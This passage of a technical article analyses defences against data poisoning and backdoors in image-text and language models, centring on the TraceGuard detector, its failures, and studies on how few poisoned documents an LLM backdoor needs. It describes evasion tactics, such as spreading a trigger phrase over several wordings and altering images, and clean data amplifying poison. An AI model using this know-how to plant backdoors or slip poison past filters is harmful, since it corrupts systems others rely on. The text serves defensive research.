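The argument can be put mathematically. Let J measure how strongly the trained model shows the behaviour the attacker wants, and suppose the attack succeeds if the poison raises J by at least κ. Let ε be the poisoned share of the data, and let Z be the set of patterns that poisoned records share, such as a trigger or a repeated phrase. The increase in J is then

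ΔJ = R + ε Σ I(z), summed over the patterns z in Z,

where I(z) is the contribution to J of the poisoned records with pattern z, relative to the size of the poison set, and R is everything that this approximation leaves out. If R alone is too small for the attack to succeed, at least one pattern must satisfy

I(z) ≥ (κ − |R|) / (ε |Z|).

Suppose κ is 0.5, R is at most 0.1 and there is one pattern. If 3 percent of the records are poisoned, I(z) must be at least 13. If only 0.3 percent are poisoned, I(z) must be at least 133, because each poisoned record has to contribute more.

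A pattern can contribute more by appearing in more of the poisoned records or by having those records reinforce one another in training. Two records reinforce each other when their gradients, the changes that training on them would make to the model, point the same way. For one linear layer of a network, the agreement between the gradients of records i and j is

⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ = ⟨hᵢ, hⱼ⟩ ⟨δᵢ, δⱼ⟩,

where h is a record's representation as it enters the layer and δ is the gradient of its loss at the layer's output. Poisoned records have the same target, so their δs should agree. A defender who hasn't trained the model can't compute δ, but can look at which records have similar representations in some other encoder.

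The derivation doesn't guarantee that this will expose the poison. The inequality applies to the model the attacker wants to corrupt, while TraceGuard measures records with a different, public encoder that may not represent the shared pattern. Clean records also share phrases and subjects. And R might not be small, because a neural network's response to many records together can differ from the sum of its responses to each. Li and colleagues therefore treat the separation between poisoned and clean records as a prediction to test.

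### TraceGuard's six features

TraceGuard computes six features for every record. In the formulas below, x is an image, y is its text, e(·) is a unit-length vector from the matching encoder, and k is the number of neighbours (10 in the experiments).

**Neighbour support** gives two of the features. The detector finds the k images most similar to a record's image and averages the similarity between the record's text and theirs:

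S_{x→y}(i) = (1/k) Σ ⟨e(yᵢ), e(yⱼ)⟩, summed over the nearest images j.

The other direction starts from the k most similar texts and averages the similarity of their images. A low value in either direction is suspicious.

Suppose a photograph of a stop sign has the caption "a speed limit sign by the road", and k is 3. The three most similar images in the corpus are all clean:

| Neighbour | Similarity of images | Similarity of captions |
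|---|---|---|
| Stop sign in a city | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Stop sign at a junction | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Stop sign in snow | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The image-to-text support is 0.40. With the caption "a stop sign by the road", the caption similarities might be 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, for a support of 0.80.

This works only while most of the neighbours are clean. If the attacker has added many similar stop signs with the same false caption, they will be one another's neighbours. With two such neighbours at 0.95 and a clean one at 0.40, the support would be 0.77, almost as high as with the right caption. In the test of five attacks, image-to-text support alone found almost none of the poison in three.

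**The support gap** takes into account how similar the neighbours are in the first place. An unusual photograph may have no close neighbours, and its caption will then differ from theirs for innocent reasons. Let ρ_x(i) be the average similarity between record i's image and its nearest images, and ρ_y(i) the same for texts. The gap is

G(i) = max{ ρ_x(i) − S_{x→y}(i), ρ_y(i) − S_{y→x}(i) }.

In the example, the image side gives 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. If the most similar captions have an average similarity of 0.85 but belong to images with an average similarity of 0.55, the text side gives 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30. The gap is the larger value, 0.50. A strange photograph with an image similarity of 0.50 and a support of 0.40 would have a gap of 0.10 on the image side.

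**Neighbour disagreement** asks whether two routes through the corpus end in the same place. One route goes from a record to its nearest images and from there to the records with the nearest texts. The other takes the steps in the opposite order. If P_x and P_y are tables with the probability of each step, the feature is the length of record i's row in their difference:

D(i) = ‖ (P_x P_y)ᵢ − (P_y P_x)ᵢ ‖.

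With a single neighbour at each step, the result is 0 if both routes end at the same record and √2 (about 1.41) if they don't. The routes for the mislabelled stop sign may well end at different records, because its image leads to stop signs and its text leads to speed limit signs.

The other two features concern short pieces of text, such as a phrase or part of an answer. **Text-span frequency** is the share of the corpus that contains the record's most common phrase. An attacker who wants the model to produce a particular phrase usually has to repeat it, though clean captions also repeat phrases such as "in the background". **Erasure gain** is the largest increase in image-to-text support from deleting one phrase. If deleting "speed limit" raises the stop sign's support from 0.40 to 0.65, the gain is 0.25, and the phrase is a likely cause of the mismatch.

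To test whether the features respond to an attack's strength, the researchers weakened five attacks without changing the number of poisoned records. Shadowcast, for example, succeeded 10, 55 and 97.2 percent of the time in its three versions. As the attacks became stronger, the poisoned records moved further from the clean ones, as predicted. But the most useful feature depended on the attack. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, neighbour disagreement detected 90 percent of Shadowcast's poison but only 9 percent of the poison in the Text-Guided Backdoor, which uses an ordinary word as its trigger. Text-span frequency detected all of the Text-Guided Backdoor's poison but only 2 percent of Shadowcast's. No feature detected more than 28 percent of the poison from BadCLIP, an attack that fits its visual trigger to the target text.

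TraceGuard makes several rankings of the records from the features and looks for records near the top of more than one ranking. It uses this agreement to decide how much data to remove.

### Results on 19 attack configurations

TraceGuard's mean recall was 98.44 percent, with a false-positive rate of 5.38 percent. The table gives recall for some of the attacks, followed by each method's averages over all 19:

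| Attack | CLIPScore | VDC | Huang and colleagues | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor | 97.40% | 98.40% | 4.80% | 100% |
| Shadowcast | 0% | 14.00% | 50.00% | 100% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9.11% | 74.65% | 4.00% | 100% |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.33% | 89.67% | 6.33% | 100% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.67% | 93.78% | 0% | 91.33% |
| Mean recall | 36.54% | 46.90% | 7.41% | 98.44% |
| Mean false-positive rate | 4.55% | 23.04% | 3.76% | 5.38% |

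BadCLIP++ is a stealthier successor to BadCLIP. ToxicTextCLIP poisons the captions instead of the images. VDC's fairly high recall on the Text-Guided Backdoor is misleading, because VDC also removed 65.52 percent of the clean records.

The researchers also trained models on the filtered data. The attack success rate, or the closest equivalent for the task, was at most 1 percent in 13 configurations and at most 10 percent in 17. Two of those 17 attacks had success rates of only 0.02 and 4.4 percent without a defence, and both rates rose slightly after filtering.

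TraceGuard failed against ToxicTextCLIP. It removed 91.33 percent of the poison, yet the attack's success rate went from 93.1 to 94.0 percent. In a follow-up experiment, removing all the poison lowered the success rate to 1.55 percent, so the few poisoned records that TraceGuard missed were enough to sustain the attack.

Filtering also reduced accuracy on clean inputs by 18.8 points for Shadowcast. Removing only the poisoned records had a similar effect, so false positives weren't the main cause. The model evidently also learned something useful from the poisoned pairs.

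The defense depends on which records are removed. For BadCLIP++, removing 5 percent of the data with TraceGuard left an attack success rate of 4.20 percent, compared with 88.80 percent when the same number of records was removed at random. Combining the features carefully also matters. When the researchers averaged the six rankings and removed the same number of records, the attacks still succeeded between 24 and 100 percent of the time in five tests.

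TraceGuard's developers reported all these results themselves in a September 2026 preprint, and they plan to release their code only once the paper is accepted. VDC and the local-density detector also looked excellent in their own developers' tests but did poorly in the preprint's. TraceGuard's recall could likewise fall when other groups test it on new data.

### Less poison and better-informed attackers

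In its own stress tests, TraceGuard failed when only a small share of the corpus was poisoned. It found none of the BadCLIP++ poison at the four nonzero rates tested below 5 percent, even though it removed 10 percent of the records each time. At 20 percent, it found all of the poison. Low rates are the realistic case for web data, because an attacker can rarely alter one record in 20.

The amount of poison can't be the whole explanation. In the main BadCLIP++ test, TraceGuard removed 5 percent of the corpus, including all the poison and 4.72 percent of the clean records, which implies only about 0.3 percent of the corpus was poisoned. The preprint doesn't explain why TraceGuard found the poison easily there but couldn't find it at similar poisoning rates in the other test. Detection also depended on what else was in the corpus. TraceGuard found all the BadCLIP++ poison when the corpus also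 contained patch-backdoor poison, but less than 1 percent of it once the researchers added two more attacks.

They next gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. This attacker could alter the poisoned images so that their neighbours agreed better with the text, spread the target phrase over two, four or eight different wordings, or do both. The table shows recall and the attack success rate in some of these tests, averaged over three training runs:

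| Attack | Change | Recall | Success without filtering | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | None | 100% | 87.40% | 4.20% |
| BadCLIP++ | Four wordings | 100% | 87.33% | 9.00% |
| BadCLIP++ | Four wordings and altered images | 1.00% | 8.07% | 10.20% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | None | 100% | 26.46% | 1.55% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Two wordings | 12.67% | 33.88% | 16.49% |
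| Text-Guided Backdoor | Eight wordings | 29.33% | 11.54% | 28.80% |

The BadCLIP++ results support the theory behind TraceGuard. The attacker could hide almost all the poison, but the hidden poison hardly worked. In MP-Nav, an attack related to Shadowcast, altering the images hid only a quarter of the poison, yet it cut the attack's success rate without filtering from 94.33 to 3.89 percent. These results show only that one way of altering images weakened these attacks. The attacker made 40 small adjustments to each image, with limits on how much any pixel could change. A more patient attacker might find poison that is both hidden and effective.

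The Text-Guided Backdoor is such a case. Using two wordings instead of one, which an attacker can do with a thesaurus, hid most of the poison without weakening the attack on average. Recall fell from 100 to 12.67 percent. The attack's success rates varied widely between training runs, so small differences in these rows mean little, but the drop in recall doesn't depend on training the model.

### How much depends on the encoder

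The main results use one version of CLIP, called ViT-B/32. The researchers repeated the detection tests with four other public encoders and left every other setting unchanged. Average recall over the 19 configurations was much lower with all of them:

| Encoder | Mean recall | Recall on BadCLIP++ | Recall on Shadowcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 72.4% | 1.00% | 3.00% |
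| CLIP RN50 | 67.4% | 100% | 2.00% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 63.3% | 61.67% | 100% |
| SigLIP Base | 28.1% | 10.33% | 100% |

The default model found all the poison from two attacks, but ViT-B/16, another OpenAI model, missed almost all of it. OpenCLIP found all of Shadowcast's poison but also removed 49.90 percent of the clean records.

This is a more serious weakness than a lower average would suggest, because a defender doesn't know which attack to expect and can't measure recall without knowing which records are poisoned. The defender therefore has no obvious way to choose the right encoder. The default encoder, ViT-B/32, may also do much better than every alternative because TraceGuard's fixed settings happen to suit it. Adjusting the settings for each encoder might narrow the gap, but a defender would need known examples of poison to do it.

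### When the reference encoder is compromised

New records can't influence a fixed public encoder, but public encoders were also trained on web data, which may have been just as easy to poison.

An encoder can acquire a backdoor by accident. Huang and colleagues ran their detector on CC3M, a public collection of captioned web images, without adding any poison. The most isolated images included near-identical pictures of a birthday cake with candles, all with the same caption. These appeared 798 times, about 0.03 percent of the dataset. The researchers then reconstructed a trigger from a CLIP model released by the open-source project OpenCLIP. Adding this pattern to ordinary test images caused the expected misclassification 98.92 percent of the time. TraceGuard's default encoder is a different model, but anyone can download a public encoder and search it for such patterns.

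Suppose the reference encoder has a backdoor that embeds any stop sign with a certain sticker near speed limit signs. An attacker adds pictures of these stop signs to a new dataset, captioned "a speed limit sign by the road". The CLIPScore between image and caption is high. The nearest images are speed limit signs with similar captions, so neighbour support rises from 0.40 to perhaps 0.80, and the support gap shrinks. Both routes through the corpus lead to speed limit signs, so there is little disagreement. Deleting "speed limit" from the caption would lower the support, so the erasure gain is zero. Only text-span frequency remains useful, because it counts phrases without using the encoder.

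A compromised encoder can also make a clean photograph of a stop sign with the same sticker and the right caption look like a mismatch, and the detector may then remove it. Such photographs would help the new model learn to ignore the sticker, so removing them can make the filtered dataset more dangerous than the original. TraceGuard's stress tests compare different encoders, but none with a backdoor.

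VDC has a similar weakness, since its multimodal model also learned from data that someone else collected. However, the attacker would need a trigger that changes most of the model's answers to several different questions to pass the check. The local-density detector, by contrast, relies on the encoder having learned the trigger, because that isolates the poisoned images.

A defender could repeat the check with a second encoder trained on separate data, which is unlikely to have the same backdoor. But uncompromised encoders also disagree. The BadCLIP++ recall was 100 percent with one CLIP model and 1 percent with another. A disagreement therefore doesn't show whether either encoder is compromised, or which one. Removing every record that either encoder flags would protect better against poison but discard more clean data.

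## Turning scores into removal decisions

A detector's scores rank records by suspicion, but they don't determine the threshold for removal. The defender doesn't know which records are poisoned, so every rule for setting that threshold relies on something else, such as a guess at the amount of poison, an assumption about how the scores are distributed, or a set of trusted records.

### Removing a fixed share

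The simplest rule removes a fixed percentage of the records, such as the highest-scoring 5 percent. Spectral signatures works this way, with the defender supplying an upper bound on the number of poisoned records. The rule doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, but it requires a good guess of how many records are poisoned. If 2,000 of 100,000 records are poisoned, then even with a perfect ranking, removing 1 percent leaves at least 1,000 of them in the data, and removing 10 percent discards at least 8,000 clean records.

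Removing the right share of records does not help if the ranking is poor. Li and colleagues tested this with TokenSwap, an attack on models that write image captions, by poisoning half of the training records. One method used the true poison rate to remove exactly the top half of a ranking. It caught only 50.80 percent of the poison, about as much as removing records at random, and the attack still succeeded 20.33 percent of the time. TraceGuard also removed half of the records but selected them differently, catching 92.13 percent of the poison and reducing the attack's success rate to 4.40 percent.

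### A multiple of the standard deviation

Another rule flags scores that are unusually high compared with the rest. VFLIP, which scores one party's vector by its distance from a prediction based on another party's, uses the threshold

t = μ + ρσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that party's scores on the training data. Cho and colleagues set ρ to 2.5 for the Imagenette photographs and to 2 for their other four datasets. A lower value would reject more clean vectors, and a higher one would let more triggers through.

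If clean scores follow a normal distribution, 2.3 percent of them lie more than 2 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.6 percent lie more than 2.5 above it. With four parties, VFLIP rejects a vector only if the other three all vote against it. If each party votes against 2.3 percent of clean vectors, the chance of rejecting a clean vector is 0.023³, or about 0.001 percent, when the votes are independent, and 2.3 percent when they always agree.

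The true figure is probably well above 0.001 percent, because all three votes are about the same vector. The bank, the phone company and the insurer are all likely to predict the shop's vector badly when a customer makes an unusual purchase there.

The scores may not be normally distributed either, because they are distances, which can't be negative and often have a long upper tail. Whatever the distribution, at most 1/(1 + k²) of the scores can lie k or more standard deviations above their own mean. For k = 2, that limit is 20 percent, so the rule guarantees much less than it would if the scores were normal.

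### How poison raises the threshold

VFLIP calculates its threshold from training vectors that already include the poison. This is generally risky because high scores raise both the mean and the standard deviation.

Suppose clean scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and poisoned scores have a mean of 5 and the same standard deviation. A threshold based on the clean scores alone would be 2, and nearly all the poison would lie above it. If a share p of the records is poisoned, the threshold becomes

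5p + 2√(1 + 25p(1 − p)).

The threshold is 4.1 at 10 percent poison and 5.5 at 20 percent. At 20 percent, it is higher than the average poisoned score, so the rule misses most of the poisoned samples.

More extreme poison doesn't solve the problem, because it raises the threshold further. At most 20 percent of all scores can lie above the threshold, so if 30 percent of the records are poisoned, the rule misses at least a third of them.

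The usual statistical remedy is to replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD). To find the MAD, one measures how far each score lies from the median and takes the median of those distances. The threshold becomes

median + 2 × 1.48 × MAD,

where the factor 1.48 makes the result match the ordinary rule when the scores are normal. A minority of extreme scores can move a median only a little. For the scores in the example, the two rules compare as follows:

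| Poisoned share | Threshold from the mean | Poison caught | Threshold from the median | Poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1 | 81% | 2.4 | 99% |
| 20% | 5.5 | 32% | 3.1 | 97% |

The median fails once poisoned scores are in the majority. The rule can also flag too many clean records when most clean scores are close together but some form a long tail. The MAD then reflects only the spread of the main group, so much of the tail lies above the threshold.

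VFLIP is less vulnerable than the example suggests, because triggered inputs score higher than the poisoned training records did. Suppose there are ten equal classes and the attacker adds a trigger of size δ to half of the records in the target class. In the simplified bank-and-shop calculation, every training record in that class has a prediction error of δ/2, and records in the other classes have no error. The threshold is then 0.05δ + 2 × 0.15δ = 0.35δ. A triggered input from another class has an error of δ, well above the threshold.

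### Fitting two groups

A third approach assumes that the scores come from two groups and estimates both, as FedRN does when it fits two bell curves to a client's losses. The fitting procedure alternates between calculating each record's probability of belonging to each curve and adjusting the curves to match these probabilities.

If f₀ and f₁ are the curves for clean and bad records and π is the estimated share of bad ones, the probability that a record with score s is clean is

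P(clean | s) = (1 − π) f₀(s) / [(1 − π) f₀(s) + π f₁(s)].

Kim and colleagues point out that FedRN's probability threshold of 0.5 can be used without a clean validation set and without knowing the true share of wrong labels.

With the scores from the earlier example and a perfect fit, the 0.5 rule puts the threshold at 2.5 + ln((1 − π)/π)/5. This is 3.4 at 1 percent poison, 2.9 at 10 percent and 2.8 at 20 percent. More poison therefore lowers this threshold but raises the one based on the mean and standard deviation.

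The fit is much less reliable when poison is rare. If one record in 1,000 is poisoned, the fit may improve more when the second curve describes a slight skew in the clean scores than when it describes the poisoned records. The procedure also returns two curves even when there is only one group. In FedRN's tests, the first client had no wrong labels, so the procedure split a set of correct ones. The average share of wrong labels was 20 or 40 percent, far more than many backdoors need.

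A probability threshold of 0.5 also gives the two kinds of error equal weight. If missing a poisoned record is 99 times as bad as losing a clean one, it makes sense to remove any record with more than a 1 percent chance of being poisoned. In the example with 1 percent poison, this lowers the score threshold from 3.4 to 2.5. Recall rises from 94 to 99 percent, and the false-positive rate rises from 0.03 to 0.6 percent.

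### Calibrating on trusted records

A defender with trusted clean records can score them and set the threshold at a high percentile of those scores. FedEDAuth uses such a percentile to decide which chip images are outliers. Poison in the suspect data can't move this threshold, and the defender can choose the false-positive rate directly.

The lowest achievable false-positive rate depends on the number of trusted records. Suppose a hospital has 99 trusted X-rays and uses their highest score as the threshold. A new clean X-ray is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it has a 1 percent chance of scoring above the threshold. A false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would require at least 999 trusted X-rays.

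These are averages over all the trusted sets the hospital might have drawn. With 99 X-rays, the chance that the actual false-positive rate is above 3 percent is 0.97⁹⁹, or about 5 percent. The calculation assumes that the trusted X-rays and the clean part of the suspect data come from the same distribution, which is often untrue when the data has several sources.

Even a correct false-positive rate does not determine recall. With a threshold that flagged 5 percent of clean records, TraceGuard's neighbour disagreement feature caught 75 percent of the poison from MP-Nav but only 16 percent from BadCLIP. Li and colleagues knew which records were clean, so they could set this threshold exactly.

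### A cut that adapts to the corpus

TraceGuard works without trusted records or an estimate of the poison rate. It combines its six features into five rankings and counts how many rankings place each record in the top 10 percent. It then chooses one ranking whose top records tend to have high counts, and looks for the point in that ranking where the counts fall.

It considers eleven possible cuts, from the top 1 percent to the top 70 percent. For a share p, the contrast c is the average count inside the top p minus the average count outside it. Among the cuts with a contrast of at least 1, TraceGuard chooses the one that maximises

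p(c − 2).

Suppose three of the cuts have these contrasts:

| Share removed, p | Contrast, c | p(c − 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 | 0.075 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 0.04 |

TraceGuard sets the removal cutoff at the top 10 percent. The top 5 percent has a higher contrast, but the next 5 percent also contains many records with high counts. Extending the cutoff to 20 percent adds mostly records with low counts.

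The formula can't easily yield a large share. Each of the five rankings has 10 percent of the records in its top tenth, so the average count over the whole corpus is 0.5. Even if the top 30 percent contained all the records with a count above zero, its average would be 0.5/0.3, or 1.67. The contrast would also be 1.67, which makes p(c − 2) negative, so any smaller cut with a contrast above 2 would score higher. The formula also can't yield zero, because TraceGuard starts with the top 1 percent if no cut reaches the minimum contrast. On three clean collections, it removed between 5 and 10 percent of the records.

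After choosing a cut, TraceGuard looks for phrases that are common among the selected records but rare in the whole corpus, and groups all the records that contain them. If it finds no such phrase, it looks for a small group at the top of a ranking followed by a steep drop in the underlying feature. Either kind of group can replace the original selection if its contrast is high enough.

This second stage, turning scores into removal decisions, can matter more than the scoring formula. For MP-Nav, the first cut flagged 5.0 percent of the poisoned records and 20.1 percent of the clean ones, while the final selection flagged all the poisoned records and 4.4 percent of the clean ones.

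Li and colleagues also compared TraceGuard with a rule that always removed 5 percent. The table gives attack success rates after training:

| Attack | No removal | Fixed 5% | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 31.14% | 58.86% | 0.91% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | 68.30% | 68.51% | 0% |
| BadCLIP++ | 91.40% | 84.60% | 3.20% |
| MP-Nav | 94.33% | 74.33% | 0.67% |
| PoisonedEncoder | 100% | 100% | 0% |

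Adapting the amount removed doesn't account for all of this large difference. In the paper's other tests of BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav, TraceGuard also removed 5 percent, so its advantage against these attacks must come from choosing different records. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the Text-Guided Backdoor's success rate varied widely between runs, so the fixed rule may not actually have made that attack stronger.

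Changing the poison rate is a better test of the adaptive removal amount. When BadCLIP++ samples made up 20 percent of the corpus, the fixed rule could remove at most a quarter of them, and the attack succeeded 97.60 percent of the time. TraceGuard removed 20.07 percent of the corpus, including all the poison, and reduced the success rate to 4.00 percent.

TraceGuard did worse against other attacks. It caught all of the Concept-Guided Backdoor's poison at a poison rate of 10 percent, but only 3.38 percent of it at a rate of 20 percent. At the higher rate, the attack still succeeded 90.35 percent of the time. Setting the cutoff to remove 20 percent of the records, the true poison rate, reduced this to 0.01 percent. When TokenSwap poisoned a quarter of the corpus, TraceGuard found all the poison but also removed a third of the clean records.

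### What the flagged records contain

How many of the flagged records are poisoned depends on how common poison is. If π is the poison rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the poisoned share of the flagged records is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

With TraceGuard's average recall of 98.44 percent and false-positive rate of 5.38 percent, a million records would give:

| Poison rate | Poisoned records flagged | Clean records flagged | Poisoned share of flagged records |
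|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,844 | 53,262 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 984 | 53,746 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 98 | 53,795 | 0.2% |

These figures are probably optimistic, since TraceGuard found no BadCLIP++ poison at the low rates tested in its stress tests.

Whether so many false positives matter depends on whether the flagged records are deleted or checked by hand. Someone assembling a million web photographs may not mind losing 5 percent of the clean ones. But at a poison rate of 0.1 percent and 30 seconds per record, checking the flagged records by hand would take about 456 hours, and only one in 56 would be poisoned. For half of the flagged records to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5.38 percent to about 0.1 percent.

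A flag is also weak evidence against the person who supplied the record. Li and colleagues warn that removing a record doesn't prove its contributor meant harm.

### How many poisoned records an attack needs

Larger datasets do not appear to make language models harder to backdoor. Researchers often describe poisoning by its share of the data, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more.

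Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Larger models were trained on more text, usually about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the input. Each poisoned document consisted of the start of an ordinary document, the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

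The attack worked on every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016 percent for the largest one. Souly and colleagues had expected that larger models might learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean data.

The researchers also continued training an existing model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 percent, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Further training on clean data slowly weakened this backdoor. The number of poisoned examples was also the main factor in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a chatbot comply with harmful requests.

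Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a model's general performance on clean text worsens as the poisoned share of its training data grows, approximately following a power law.

If a backdoor needs n poisoned records to survive, and a detector with recall r misses records at random, the attacker has to insert about

n / (1 − r)

of them. With n = 250 and a recall of 98.44 percent, that is about 16,000 records, or 64 times as many as without the detector. This makes the attack harder, but the required number doesn't grow with the dataset. In a collection of 100 million records, 16,000 would be 0.016 percent. An attacker who knows what kind of record the detector tends to miss could manage with far fewer.

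The number of false positives grows with the dataset. At TraceGuard's average rates, finding 246 of 250 poisoned records would mean also flagging about 54,000 clean records in a dataset of one million, and 5.4 million in a dataset of 100 million.

A fixed number of poisoned records also becomes harder to see in the overall distribution of scores as the dataset grows. In a million records, TraceGuard's smallest initial cut contains 10,000. If that cut included all 250 poisoned records, each with the maximum count of 5, they would contribute only 0.125 to the cut's average count. The cut could still catch them, but their effect on the contrast would be tiny. Only the second stage, which looks for shared phrases and small groups, would have much chance of isolating them.

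### When the missed records are enough

The few poisoned records that TraceGuard missed were enough to sustain ToxicTextCLIP. To measure their effect, Li and colleagues removed different sets of records and trained a model on what remained:

| Records removed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 81.16% |
| All those selected by TraceGuard | 91.72% |
| Only the poisoned ones that TraceGuard detected | 78.98% |
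| All the poisoned ones | 1.55% |
| Clean ones chosen at random | 94.42% |

Removing only the poisoned pairs that TraceGuard detected hardly reduced the attack's success rate. Based on the reported percentages, TraceGuard appears to have missed about 78 of some 900 poisoned pairs, and removing those too would have stopped the attack. A detector with 91 percent recall can therefore offer almost no protection.

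This complicates assigning a fixed penalty to every missed record. If 78 poisoned pairs are enough for the attack to work, reducing the number from 900 to 78 does very little to weaken it, but removing some or all of the remaining 78 may weaken it a great deal. The defender doesn't know how many pairs the attack needs and can't measure its success rate without knowing the trigger.

False positives may also help the attacker. The attack succeeded more often when the researchers also removed the clean records TraceGuard had selected, and more often still when they removed only clean records. This may be because fewer clean pairs remained to counteract the poison. But each condition had only one training run, so the differences between the higher success rates could be due to chance.

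### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can make poison more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The answers in the resulting 5,000 poisoned examples contained only numbers. A second copy of the model, trained on these examples alone, never answered in German.

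The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the original model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model replied in German to 72.0 percent of ordinary questions when the prompt mentioned Michael, and to none when it didn't. Training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger. A model trained only on these examples could link the German-speaking trait to the task of continuing lists just as well as to the name Michael. The clean examples contain the same task without the name or the trait, which makes the name the better predictor of the trait. Turner and colleagues solved a similar problem with clean-label poison by making the bird harder to recognise.

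Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple regression model. If there are n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)).

Here q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constant a describes how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task, and c describes how hard it is to link the trait to the trigger. With q = 1 and the researchers' values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 clean examples are added. The researchers chose these constants to illustrate the pattern, so the close match with the experiment is not independent evidence for the model.

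Unrelated clean data didn't have this effect on the number lists. When the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the model never answered in German. The effect also required a minimum amount of poison. With 100,000 clean lists, one model needed about 500 poisoned examples, while another needed a few thousand in a training set of 30,000. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 is therefore not a universal minimum, and the ToxicTextCLIP test suggests that some attacks need fewer.

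The effect isn't limited to language models. Clarke and colleagues also trained a small network on handwritten digits, including 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and the label "7". The network then classified 9.8 percent of patched images of other digits as sevens. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5 percent.

L always falls as n_p falls, so removing poisoned records still helps. But testing a suspicious contributor's data by training a trial model on it alone could mislead a defender about whether to remove it. With the 5,000 number lists, the trial model would never answer in German, and the defender might accept the data. The backdoor would appear only after the defender combined these lists with clean ones from other contributors.

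## Keeping clean but unusual records

On data with no poison in it, every record that a detector removes is a mistake. Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard, their detector for captioned images, on such data. It removed 5 to 10 percent of the records when all of them came from one source, and 20 percent when the researchers mixed four sources in equal numbers. Some sources lost far more of the mixture than others:

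| Source | Share removed |
|---|---|
| CC3M (captioned web images) | 41.42% |
| CIRR (a collection for image search) | 25.77% |
| COCO, training part | 7.07% |
| COCO, validation part | 5.73% |

CC3M had lost only 5.00 percent when filtered on its own. It lost more in the mixture, probably because its web captions looked odd next to COCO's. The two COCO sets are parts of the same collection, so half of the mixture followed one style of captioning. After filtering, CC3M's share of the mixture falls from 25 to 18 percent and COCO's rises from 50 to 58 percent. Someone who added web images to make a dataset more varied would lose much of that variety.

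Comparing sources is likely to flag clean records that are merely unusual. If only one hospital has seen a rare disease, its X-rays of that disease will have no match in other hospitals' data. A small clinic with an old scanner may have ordinary patients, but all its images will differ from those of other sources. A phrase that is common in a minority dialect may appear in only one contributor's text. In each case the detector correctly finds that the records are unusual, but the reason is unrelated to an attack.

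### What a model loses with a rare record

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, call records that look very different from the rest of their class "atypical". They say that such records are statistically indistinguishable from outliers and wrongly labelled records, and that a network can learn them only by memorising their labels. The memorisation value measures how much a record's own presence in the training data matters:

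mem(i) = Pr[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained with record i ] − Pr[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained without it ].

Suppose 95 of 100 models trained with a tuberculosis X-ray classify it correctly, but only 30 of 100 models trained without it do. Its memorisation value is the difference between these rates, 0.65. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, about 40 percent of the training images have a value above 0.15, so atypical records can make up a large part of a dataset.

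*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) found that memorising unusual training images significantly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images. Each training image was usually paired with only one test image, and vice versa, so when a filter removes the training image, there may be no other record to take its place.

Poisoned records can have low memorisation values. If 250 stop signs have the same sticker and the label "speed limit", a model trained without one of them will still learn the sticker from the other 249. In principle, this distinguishes a group of poisoned records from a lone rare record, which would have a high value. But a single mislabelled record would also have a high value, and measuring the values directly requires training many models.

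Keeping every atypical record isn't always best for the model, either. Xu and colleagues found that including atypical records lowered accuracy on typical images from 92 to 85 percent in adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small changes to its inputs. They attribute the drop, which didn't occur in ordinary training, to records that resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple.

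### Detectors that expect to find poison

ASSET, the detector by Pan and colleagues, trains a model to lower its loss on a small set of clean records while raising the same loss on the suspect data. The two effects roughly cancel for ordinary clean records, but poisoned records end up with a high loss. To strengthen the contrast, a preliminary round picks out the most suspicious records, and the main round raises the loss only on those. A clean record that resembles nothing in the small clean set could also end up with a high loss.

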